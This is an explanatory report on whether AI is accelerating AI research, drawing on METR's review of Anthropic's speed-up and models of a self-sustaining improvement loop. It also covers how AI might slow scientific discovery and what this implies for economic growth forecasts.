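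Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. The latest increase came from adding newer internal models. According to the post, one could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

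Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the wider comparison is probably misleading.

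METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was, the simplest reading is that AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that Anthropic would have sped up by about a fifth without AI.

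The doubling may not carry over to AI ability in general. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

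Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR got free use of Anthropic's models but took no other payment from the company. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In a stock-market filing on 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

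### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this in September 2026 by multiplying three numbers. Progress is self-sustaining if

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, and u is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's index. The 6.5 means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. If r = 1, u must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

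The threshold is 15% because, at that value, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. That raises research effort by 1%, which eventually yields another 1% gain in efficiency, so each round of gains is as large as the last.

The estimate of u starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain puts u at about 9% per point, compounded.

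At 9%, each round of the loop produces a gain about 0.56 times as large as the one before, so an initial gain of 1% eventually adds up to about 2.3%. A loop this weak would still more than double the progress that comes from staff and chips, but progress would slow again if those inputs stopped growing. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold.

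Several of the inputs are guesses. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling every year. They had no data on what companies spend on running AI researchers, so they left that spending out of the growth in effort. If that spending is growing as fast as OpenAI's figures suggest, r is lower and the threshold is higher. But one estimate they cite has efficiency growing tenfold a year across all stages of development. That would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, which a u of 9% would exceed.

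They consider the 6.5 figure better measured, but it is based on the assumption that a better algorithm and a larger computer are interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues' results on scale cast doubt on that assumption.

The fourfold gain is the least reliable number. It comes from a staff survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that staff are only one input to research. If people account for a third of research spending, and σ between people and compute is 1, making them four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

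This correction explains much of why Naam is more pessimistic. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but the gap between 9% and 15% is less than twofold. At 3% a point, the gap is about fivefold, and if AI only doubled staff productivity, it would be about elevenfold. His range is therefore reasonable for the period before mid-2026.

It is less reliable as a forecast. The OpenAI tasks he cites measure work done without human help. That matters for a fully automated loop, but not for the acceleration METR found, where people still direct the research. METR's findings also weaken his argument that progress has not sped up. Naam himself calls for better data and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

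### When agents have picked the easy improvements

A loop that gives large gains at first may weaken as it runs. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheaper to run but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

h·e^(−aP−bM) + (1−h)·e^(−aP)

where h is the share within the robot's reach, P and M are spending on people and machines, and a and b are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose AI agents can reach 40% of the possible improvements to an algorithm and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (a = 0.1 and b = 1).

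| Units of spending | Improvements left, people only | Improvements left, agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 82% | 65% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 60% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them after about five units. With these numbers, a company should spend the first 1.8 units on agents, which removes a third of the possible improvements, and everything after that on people. People then continue at the same proportional rate as before, so each new generation of agents produces a jump without changing the underlying pace of research.

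Some evidence fits this pattern. In a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. AI systems helped with four recent improvements, two of which saved about 1% each. Muon, a training method that people developed for the contest, saved 21%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes, kept about 20 and made training 11% faster, but he did not consider the changes groundbreaking.

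Cunningham and colleagues report that METR also measured how much additional spending improves speed in the same competition. Human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements for much less, but stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agent result comes from a single run on a small problem that people had already worked on for two years, so it may not represent what agents can find inside a company.

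Some of the improvements that AI agents find make the next generation of agents more capable. Suppose 100 improvements raise agents' capabilities enough to put another 120 within reach. If that ratio holds, the next round yields 144, and progress keeps accelerating. If the first 100 put only 80 within reach, the next round yields 64, and progress dies out after about 500 improvements in all. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how many improvements lie just beyond agents' current capabilities, and no public data measure that.

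The model also leaves out the new supply of easy discoveries that each deep one creates. When a person invents a new design, agents can tune it. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this and add that frequent model releases would make the separate jumps from deep discoveries look like smooth progress. METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

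### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already improves AI, but argues that friction reduces the gain from each cycle. He expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive.

Part of the loss occurs because agents are good at raising one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model without harming its other abilities. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training lies in the final 1 to 3% of performance. He recalls that when he was a doctoral student, people had similar hopes for software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

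He also expects little from adding more agents. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can manage three or four agents at once, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/N)

where p is the share of the work that N agents can divide among themselves. If p is 90%, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast, a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number can make it more than ten times as fast. Finally, people will still decide who gets the chips. Today's automated experiments cost less than $1 million a day, and Lambert doubts that companies will hand over billions of dollars of compute to agents that nobody supervises.

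OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts against the strongest version of Lambert's argument. He thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, and about that many agents worked on the successful attempt. But OpenAI's researchers steered them, and a proof doesn't need experiments on scarce chips. METR's finding is less of a problem for him than it might seem, because he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. He says the bottom of every S-shaped curve feels like an exponential. One year of faster progress can't show whether the curve is S-shaped or exponential.

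### Why a weak loop could strengthen quickly

The 9% estimate is an average over 16 index points, but the next round of the loop depends on how much the latest points raise productivity. Suppose AI had made staff 1.5 times as productive after the first 12 points and four times as productive after all 16. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 28%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to add more than earlier ones. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

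Simple arithmetic gives a reason. Suppose each new model instantly takes over another tenth of all research work and scores three points higher than the last. By the 15% rule, each model then has to make research somewhat more than 50% faster for the loop to sustain itself. The first model speeds research up by only 11%, because nine-tenths of the work remains. The fifth adds 20% and the eighth adds 50%. The ninth doubles the speed by cutting the remaining work from a fifth to a tenth. The loop would therefore measure as too weak for eight generations and strong enough in the ninth. If AI never got past 80% of the work, the first eight measurements would be the same, but the loop would never reach the threshold.

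Anthropic's staff report rapidly growing productivity gains. In October 2026, those with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would meet the 15% threshold only if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Even if the twelvefold gain were real and people were a third of the research input, total research effort would rise only 2.3-fold.

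The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects a sudden change because one has already happened in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics in the ways that matter, since computers can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. He calculates that once AI matched the best human researchers, each copy would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, working ten times as fast and never stopping.

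The comparison holds for the parts of AI research where progress is measured by a score. It is weaker for open-ended questions, where agents were still failing in the summer of 2026. A mathematician who works 50 times as fast can also write 50 times as many proofs, but an AI researcher still has to wait for experiments to finish.

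## Could an economy that relies on AI discover less than one that relies on people?

AI could speed up AI research and still slow discovery elsewhere. The first section called this a shortfall, meaning that progress continues but more slowly than it would have without AI. AI can cause a shortfall only if it helps each user enough to be worth adopting but damages something they all rely on, such as the variety of their ideas, the knowledge they share or the income that pays for research. Weak AI could not cause one by itself, because researchers would ignore a useless tool.

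### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether it had used AI, and experts checked a sample of the model's decisions. The model identified about 311,000 papers that had, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period came before LLMs, so the results mainly concern older kinds of machine learning.

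Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.8 times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.4 years earlier. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how widely batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI-assisted papers were typically spread 4.6% less widely than other batches. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign of overlapping work. In the idea production function, more overlap means a lower λ.

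The researchers' explanation is that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. The supply of data was linked to where scientists used AI, while funding priorities and a subject's original popularity had almost nothing to do with it.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. The productivity gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but part of it may arise because they count anyone with at least one paper that used AI as an AI user. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, someone with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of counting as a user, and someone with three papers only a 3% chance. Productive scientists would therefore be more likely to count as AI users even if AI did nothing for them. The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for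 Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators, quotes an earlier version in which AI users published only 67% more papers.

The 4.6% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show whether AI has narrowed science as a whole. Adding a narrow set of papers to a broad one doesn't reduce the total range of subjects covered. That range shrinks only if AI draws scientists away from subjects they would otherwise have studied.

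Suppose a field has 100 open problems and 100 projects, and each project picks a problem at random and solves it. Because some projects pick the same problem, they solve only about 63 different ones. If AI triples the number of projects but draws them all to the 40 problems with the most data, they produce three times as many results but solve only those 40 problems, about a third fewer than before. If AI instead narrowed the choice to 95 problems, 300 projects would solve about 91 of them, and even 105 projects would solve slightly more than the original 100 did.

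A narrowing of the size that Hao and colleagues measured therefore looks much too small to cause a shortfall, unless the neglected problems matter far more than the others. Hao and colleagues fear that they do, because questions about the origins of natural phenomena often come with little data. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), which reviews this evidence, says that in theory AI could raise or lower scientific creativity overall, because it may make it easier to search near existing work but discourage searches further away.

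### Better on average but more alike

Scientists in those data chose whether to use AI, so an experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them story ideas from an LLM. Six hundred evaluators made 3,519 assessments of 293 stories.

The evaluators found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the gains were largest for the less creative writers. But those stories were also more alike. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that writers who get better reviews have a reason to use AI again, even though the collection becomes less varied as more writers do so.

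The loss of variety matters more in research than the average rating suggests, because technology advances through the best ideas. In the earlier model of research as random draws, suppose idea quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AI raises the mean to 0.25 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.9.

| Ideas tried | Best idea without AI | Best idea with AI |
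|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.17 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 4.63 |

A small team that tries ten ideas gains from AI, so every such team would be right to adopt it. But if they all did, a field that tries thousands of ideas would make less progress.

These numbers are only an illustration. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were, not how much their quality varied, and a set of similar ideas can still include a very good one. AI may also let researchers try more ideas. If the field in the third row tried 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000, its best idea would reach about 3.7, compared with 3.24 without AI. But the extra ideas would have to differ from each other, and most of the ideas from the system that Si and colleagues tested were duplicates.

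### More papers than anyone can read

Even varied and valuable ideas are of little use if nobody notices them. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a "production–progress paradox". The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the measures they review, progress has been constant or slowing. They argue that the flood of papers is part of the problem. Scientists can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already famous, and authors who want to be read stay close to it. Universities make this worse by judging researchers on how much they publish. If so, using AI to write papers faster would do little to speed up progress, because the limit is how much scientists can read.

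Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, ten of them important, and a researcher reads 100 at random. On average, she finds one important paper a year. If AI raises the total to 3,000 papers, 15 of them important, and she still reads 100, she finds one only every two years on average, even though the field is producing more important work.

The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the argument. Part of it is a decline in the disruptiveness index, which came at least partly from missing references in the data. Nobel prizes have also been going to older work. In 1970, 90% of the winning discoveries had appeared within the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that prize committees may be taking longer to recognise important work. Also, if problems were getting harder, progress would stay flat while papers multiplied, even if the extra papers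 did no harm.

AI may also read papers for people. A tool that searched all 3,000 papers and found most of the important ones would leave the researcher better informed than before. The AI judges described earlier were poor at judging research ideas, but finished papers may be easier to judge.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second concern is error. They have collected flaws in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. A typical mistake is to test a model on its training data, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Errors like these slow discovery when other scientists build on them. In one review they cite, none of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 had produced a clinically useful tool. AI can also find errors, and at least two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, already use it to check published papers. But even with better tools, journals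 and funders still give scientists little reason to look for mistakes.

Their deepest worry is that scientists will settle for predictions they can't explain. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the motions of the planets well for centuries. Whenever an observation didn't fit, they added another small circle to a planet's path. The Sun-centred model won because it explained the same motions more simply and led to better questions, even though it didn't predict better at first. AI could make the modern equivalent of adding circles so easy that nobody looks for the simpler explanation. φ would then fall, because each result would help less with the next.

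Accurate prediction can also lead to discovery. Nineteenth-century astronomers could calculate Mercury's orbit precisely enough to see that the planet's motion differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the difference. AI predictions can lead to discoveries in this way only if scientists still investigate the cases where those predictions fail.

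### When people stop learning

Someone has to know enough to recognise such a failure. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to shared knowledge when AI gives people answers they would otherwise have worked out. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case to help her patient learns about that patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to medical knowledge. If AI assesses the patient for her, she has less reason to do this work, so she adds less to medical knowledge.

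General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. Let X be the stock of it and f the amount that people's learning adds each period. Then

next period's X = 1/(s + 1/(X + f))

where s is how fast the world changes. With s = 0.05 and f = 1, the stock stays at 4. If people learn half as much, it settles at 2.9. If they stop learning altogether, it falls to 0.8 after 20 periods and keeps shrinking towards zero.

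This can happen even if people stop learning gradually. When general knowledge is scarce, people gain less from learning about a particular case, so they learn less and general knowledge becomes scarcer. When the stock of general knowledge is near zero, halving it cuts the learning needed to maintain it to a quarter and reduces the reward for learning by about 30%. The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to that reward. If the elasticity is 2, learning falls to half, which is still more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, learning falls to an eighth, and knowledge continues to shrink.

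If the elasticity is above 4, sufficiently accurate AI leads to collapse from any starting point. Below 4, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate AI still leaves people with less general knowledge. In both cases, people are best off in the long run with AI of limited accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider capping accuracy, after a temporary ban if knowledge has already fallen too low.

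*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity. A value of 4 would be high, since a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut learning by a third. The Stone Center, which issued the paper, notes in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), that learning responds less in professions with compulsory training. Medical students, for example, have to pass the same examinations however good the AI is.

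The model also leaves out people whose main job is to produce and pass on general knowledge. *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, by Robbins, compares them to grandmothers, who kept working for their families after they stopped having children in every human population studied. Experienced teachers, researchers and practitioners don't depend on the reward that AI takes away. Suppose such people add 0.2 to the stock in the example above each period, whatever everyone else does. If all other learning stopped, the stock would settle at 1.9, nearly half its old level, instead of vanishing.

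The most important assumption for this report is that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension where AI supplies a fixed amount each period, even as its advice improves. Knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate AI still reduces it. But an AI that gets better at advising patients may also get better at studying diseases, as the recent results in mathematics suggest. If AI's contribution grew as fast as people's shrank, the stock of knowledge would stay at 4.

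The model is also about keeping up with a changing world rather than discovery. X can't exceed 1/s (20 in the example) however much people learn, so the model has no long-run growth for AI to slow down. A collapse would affect growth indirectly, by leaving fewer people able to do research or judge the research that machines do.

Some evidence suggests that people have begun to share less. Kallel and El Louadi describe a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. It found that questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the first link in the model, but it doesn't measure knowledge. Programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats, or the questions they stopped asking may have been easy ones whose answers added little. They may also spend the time they save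 on harder problems, which could add more to shared knowledge than the old answers did.

Training fewer beginners could do more lasting harm. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms that automate entry-level work slow long-term growth, because beginners no longer learn unwritten skills from experts. In the data from Hao and colleagues, scientific teams that used AI had 1.99 junior scientists on average, compared with 2.89 in other teams. Science may still be training as many people overall, though, because there could be more teams.

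### Models trained on their own output

If people publish less, AI systems will have less human writing to learn from, and more of the material online will be AI-generated. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), whose study Kallel and El Louadi summarise, trained successive generative models on the output of earlier ones. The models deteriorated and gradually lost the rare cases in the original data.

For example, suppose 1% of medical texts mention a rare disease, and a model learns from a sample of 100 texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the model will never write about it, and neither will any later model trained only on its output. Even if the first model does learn about the disease, a later generation can lose it in the same way.

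This depends on AI text replacing the original data. If developers keep the human texts and add AI text to them, a disease described in the human texts stays in the data. Fields where answers are easy to check are also safer, because developers can filter out the models' mistakes.

Old texts can't describe a disease that first appears next year. A doctor, or a machine with the right instruments, has to observe it. A fall in new observations is therefore a greater threat to discovery than AI text in the training data.

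### If AI makes copying cheap

A firm that could make a new discovery may decide that it wouldn't be profitable. Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose model of automation appeared earlier, also consider the possibility that AI could reduce the reward for innovation by helping rivals study and imitate new products. The inventor would then have less time to earn back the cost of the research.

If copying ends an inventor's profits, then

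value of an invention = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance of being copied)

An invention that earns $10 million a year until it is copied is worth $67 million if the interest rate is 5% and the chance of copying is 10% a year, so a firm would spend $50 million to make it. If AI raises the chance of copying to 45% a year, the value falls to $20 million and the firm drops the project.

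But if AI also cut the research cost from $50 million to $15 million, the project would be worthwhile again. Cheap copying reduces innovation only if it lowers the reward by more than AI lowers the cost. Patents can slow imitation, and a firm that expects to lose its lead soon has a reason to start its next product earlier. Users also gain from the copies, which are cheaper and reach more people.

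Past experience doesn't settle which effect is stronger. In the study of US manufacturing mentioned earlier, firms earned higher returns on research even as their inventions went out of date faster. But both inventors and their rivals relied mostly on human engineers. AI could help imitators more than inventors, because a finished product gives imitators a clear target, and the earlier evidence suggests that AI does best when it has one.

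### A boom that ends in decline

AI could also reduce the income that people save and invest. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, presents a model in which smart machines can, under certain conditions, put so many people out of good work that nobody can afford what the machines produce. The economy can boom before this happens.

The process starts with software, because code lasts. Suppose firms use 100 units of it and a fifth goes out of date each year, so programmers write 20 new units a year. AI then makes code last longer, so that only 5% goes out of date each year. Each unit is now more useful, so firms want 200. Programmers are in great demand while firms build up the extra 100 units. After that, firms need only ten new units a year, half as many as before the boom. Programmers' wages fall because firms can keep using code that has already been written.

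Lower wages then reduce saving. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. Workers save a fifth of their pay, or 12, which is just enough to replace machines and buildings as they wear out. Owners are mostly retired and spend everything they receive. If automation raises output to 110 but cuts wages to 40, saving drops to 8, which is too little to replace all the capital that wears out, so output and wages later fall. Future workers could end up poorer than if nobody had invented the software.

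The decline depends heavily on how much the owners save. If they saved 15% of their income in this example, total saving would rise slightly, from 18 to 18.5, and the capital stock would not shrink. In practice, companies reinvest much of their profit, and rich households tend to save a larger share of their income than poor ones.

In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda find that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when people save little, goods that robots can make easily replace goods that they can't, and workers depend more on traditional equipment. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots leave people worse off, while large ones leave them better off in the long run. Both teams conclude that governments could prevent the losses by redistributing income, for example from the old who own the robots to the young who work.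 Benzell and colleagues warn that cruder measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights, can make things worse.

These models explain how income could fall, but not how discovery could. They assume that people write the new code. If AI writes it, a collapse in programmers' wages doesn't stop the supply of new software, though it may still reduce the savings that pay for chips and laboratories.

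### Better tools and weaker institutions

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, is more hopeful about machines than about the societies that use them. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he accepts that growth from capital, trade and better allocation runs into diminishing returns, but doubts that technology does, because new tools keep making new science possible. Better microscopes in the nineteenth century let biologists see bacteria clearly, which he thinks led to perhaps the most beneficial discovery in history. X-ray crystallography, which reveals the structure of molecules, has contributed to more than 20 Nobel prizes.

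Pessimists say that inventors have already made the easy discoveries. Mokyr replies that science provides better tools for reaching harder ones, and that the most valuable discoveries may be among the hardest. He regards AI as the newest such tool and calls it a "fabulous" research assistant. A tool that makes many later discoveries easier raises φ in the idea production function.

His examples are all tools that worked, so they show that a tool can open up a field but not how often that happens. He also cites a case in which better tools did not stop costs from rising. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years since 1950, even though researchers gained computers, gene sequencing and many other tools.

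Mokyr thinks the main danger is political. Innovation needs rewards for original thinkers, open competition between ideas, freedom for scientists to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent. He sees economic nationalism, populism, hostility to immigrants and misinformation as threats to these conditions, and worries that institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes. In the published version of the lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), he argues that people can generate the knowledge they need to deal with climate change and ageing populations. He adds that there is "no guarantee" that institutions will respond in time.

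AI doesn't cause most of these threats. A slowdown that came from them would count as a shortfall caused by AI only if AI made the institutions worse, for instance by spreading misinformation or by changing society faster than governments could adapt. Mokyr raises both possibilities but doesn't estimate either.

### Observed effects and model results

Only the experiment on stories establishes cause and effect under controlled conditions, but it studied only fiction. Questions on Stack Overflow fell soon enough after ChatGPT's release that AI is the likely cause. AI papers cluster around data-rich subjects, and the scientists who wrote them produce more, but both findings are correlations. Flaws in papers that used machine learning are well documented, but nobody has shown that AI has increased errors in science overall. None of this research measured whether the total number of discoveries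 rose or fell.

The collapse of shared knowledge, the loss of innovation to copying, and the boom that ends in decline are all results of models. Each occurs only at certain values of a quantity that researchers have yet to measure in an economy with capable AI. The first depends on how readily people stop learning, the second on how much more AI helps imitators than inventors, and the third on how much the owners of AI save.

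The earlier example of two research tasks shows roughly how far people's contribution would have to fall before total research declined. Machines do one task and people do the other, with σ = 0.5. If machines become ten times as productive, research rises 1.8-fold. If people's contribution also falls by a quarter, research still rises 1.4-fold. It drops below its original level only if people's contribution falls by more than 47%, or by more than 50% if machines are infinitely productive. With σ = 2, machines that are ten times as productive would alone produce 2.5 times as much research as before, so research would rise even if people stopped contributing.

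## What does this mean for forecasts of transformative AI?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. Part of the gap comes from real disagreement about AI, but people also tend to treat three different forecasts as one: how fast AI's abilities will grow, how fast other science and technology will advance, and how fast GDP will rise.

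### Abilities, discoveries and output

AI can improve AI with fairly narrow abilities, such as writing code, running experiments and telling which change made a model better. Raising GDP takes much broader abilities, because GDP includes everything people pay for, from haircuts to roads and hospital care. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse. AI may be able to chart a patient's vital signs and order supplies for the ward, but it can't bathe the patient, and the nurse would still have to do that even if AI designed a better successor every week.

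AI progress could therefore accelerate while GDP barely responds, as happened with computing. Conversable Economist (2026) notes that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth is no faster. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, adds that another doubling of farm productivity would barely show up in GDP statistics. These comparisons are limited, however, because AI might learn more kinds of work than computers or tractors could.

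Progress in other sciences could lag behind AI too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. GDP can also understate the value of discoveries. If AI research gave people decades of extra healthy life, GDP would include the price of the treatment but not the value of the added years.

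### Two older forecasts

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US TFP by at most 0.71% over ten years. Cunningham lists Acemoglu's inputs: AI could help with 20% of tasks, firms would find it profitable to use on 23% of those within ten years (4.6% of all tasks), and it would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Multiplying 4.6% by 27%, and then by labour's share of costs, a little under 0.6, gives about 0.7%. The calculation leaves out any effect of AI on research.

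Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth started from history instead. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* explains that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from about 0.3% a year to 3%, and that Davidson expects AI to raise it tenfold again, to 30%, as machines take over more of the work. This forecast depends heavily on how the historical increase is measured. If growth before the Industrial Revolution was really 0.03%, the same reasoning would predict 300%. If growth can rise only by about as many percentage points as it did then, the prediction would be about 6%.

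The stronger part of the case is that machines able to do people's work can also build more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to this argument, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled out a tenfold acceleration. The same year, Davidson published a model that tied the speed of automation to the growth of computing power.

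So far, GDP has been closer to what Acemoglu expected. In May 2026, Bank of America put AI's measured effect at 0.1%, compared with global growth of 3.5%, according to Fortune (2026). The bank expects the eventual boom to be ten times as large. Light use may help explain why most executives report no effect on productivity yet. In a survey of 6,000 executives, summarised by Princeton University (2026), about 70% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expect AI to double productivity growth over the next three years.

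None of this settles the argument. Davidson's 30% forecast was about machines that can replace people across the economy, which nobody has built. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, and adoption may already be ahead of it. The working paper behind Anthropic's scenarios estimates that by mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those. That is 1.4% of all tasks, nearly a third of Acemoglu's total for the decade, although the two definitions differ somewhat.

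### From abilities to GDP

That paper, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, uses nearly the same formula as Acemoglu:

rise in TFP ≈ 0.6 × (share of tasks AI can affect) × (share of those it is used for) × (gain per task)

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the gain is in logarithms. Korinek and colleagues mainly change the formula's inputs between the three scenarios, and they don't assign a probability to any scenario.

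| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

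GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes capital more profitable, which attracts investment. In the extreme scenario the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

Adoption matters as much as ability in this formula. If AI had the abilities of the extreme scenario but people used it for only 20% of the tasks it could affect, TFP would rise by about 5% instead of 13%. In *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek told Michigan Public that AI would have no economic impact if nobody used it, however amazing it was.

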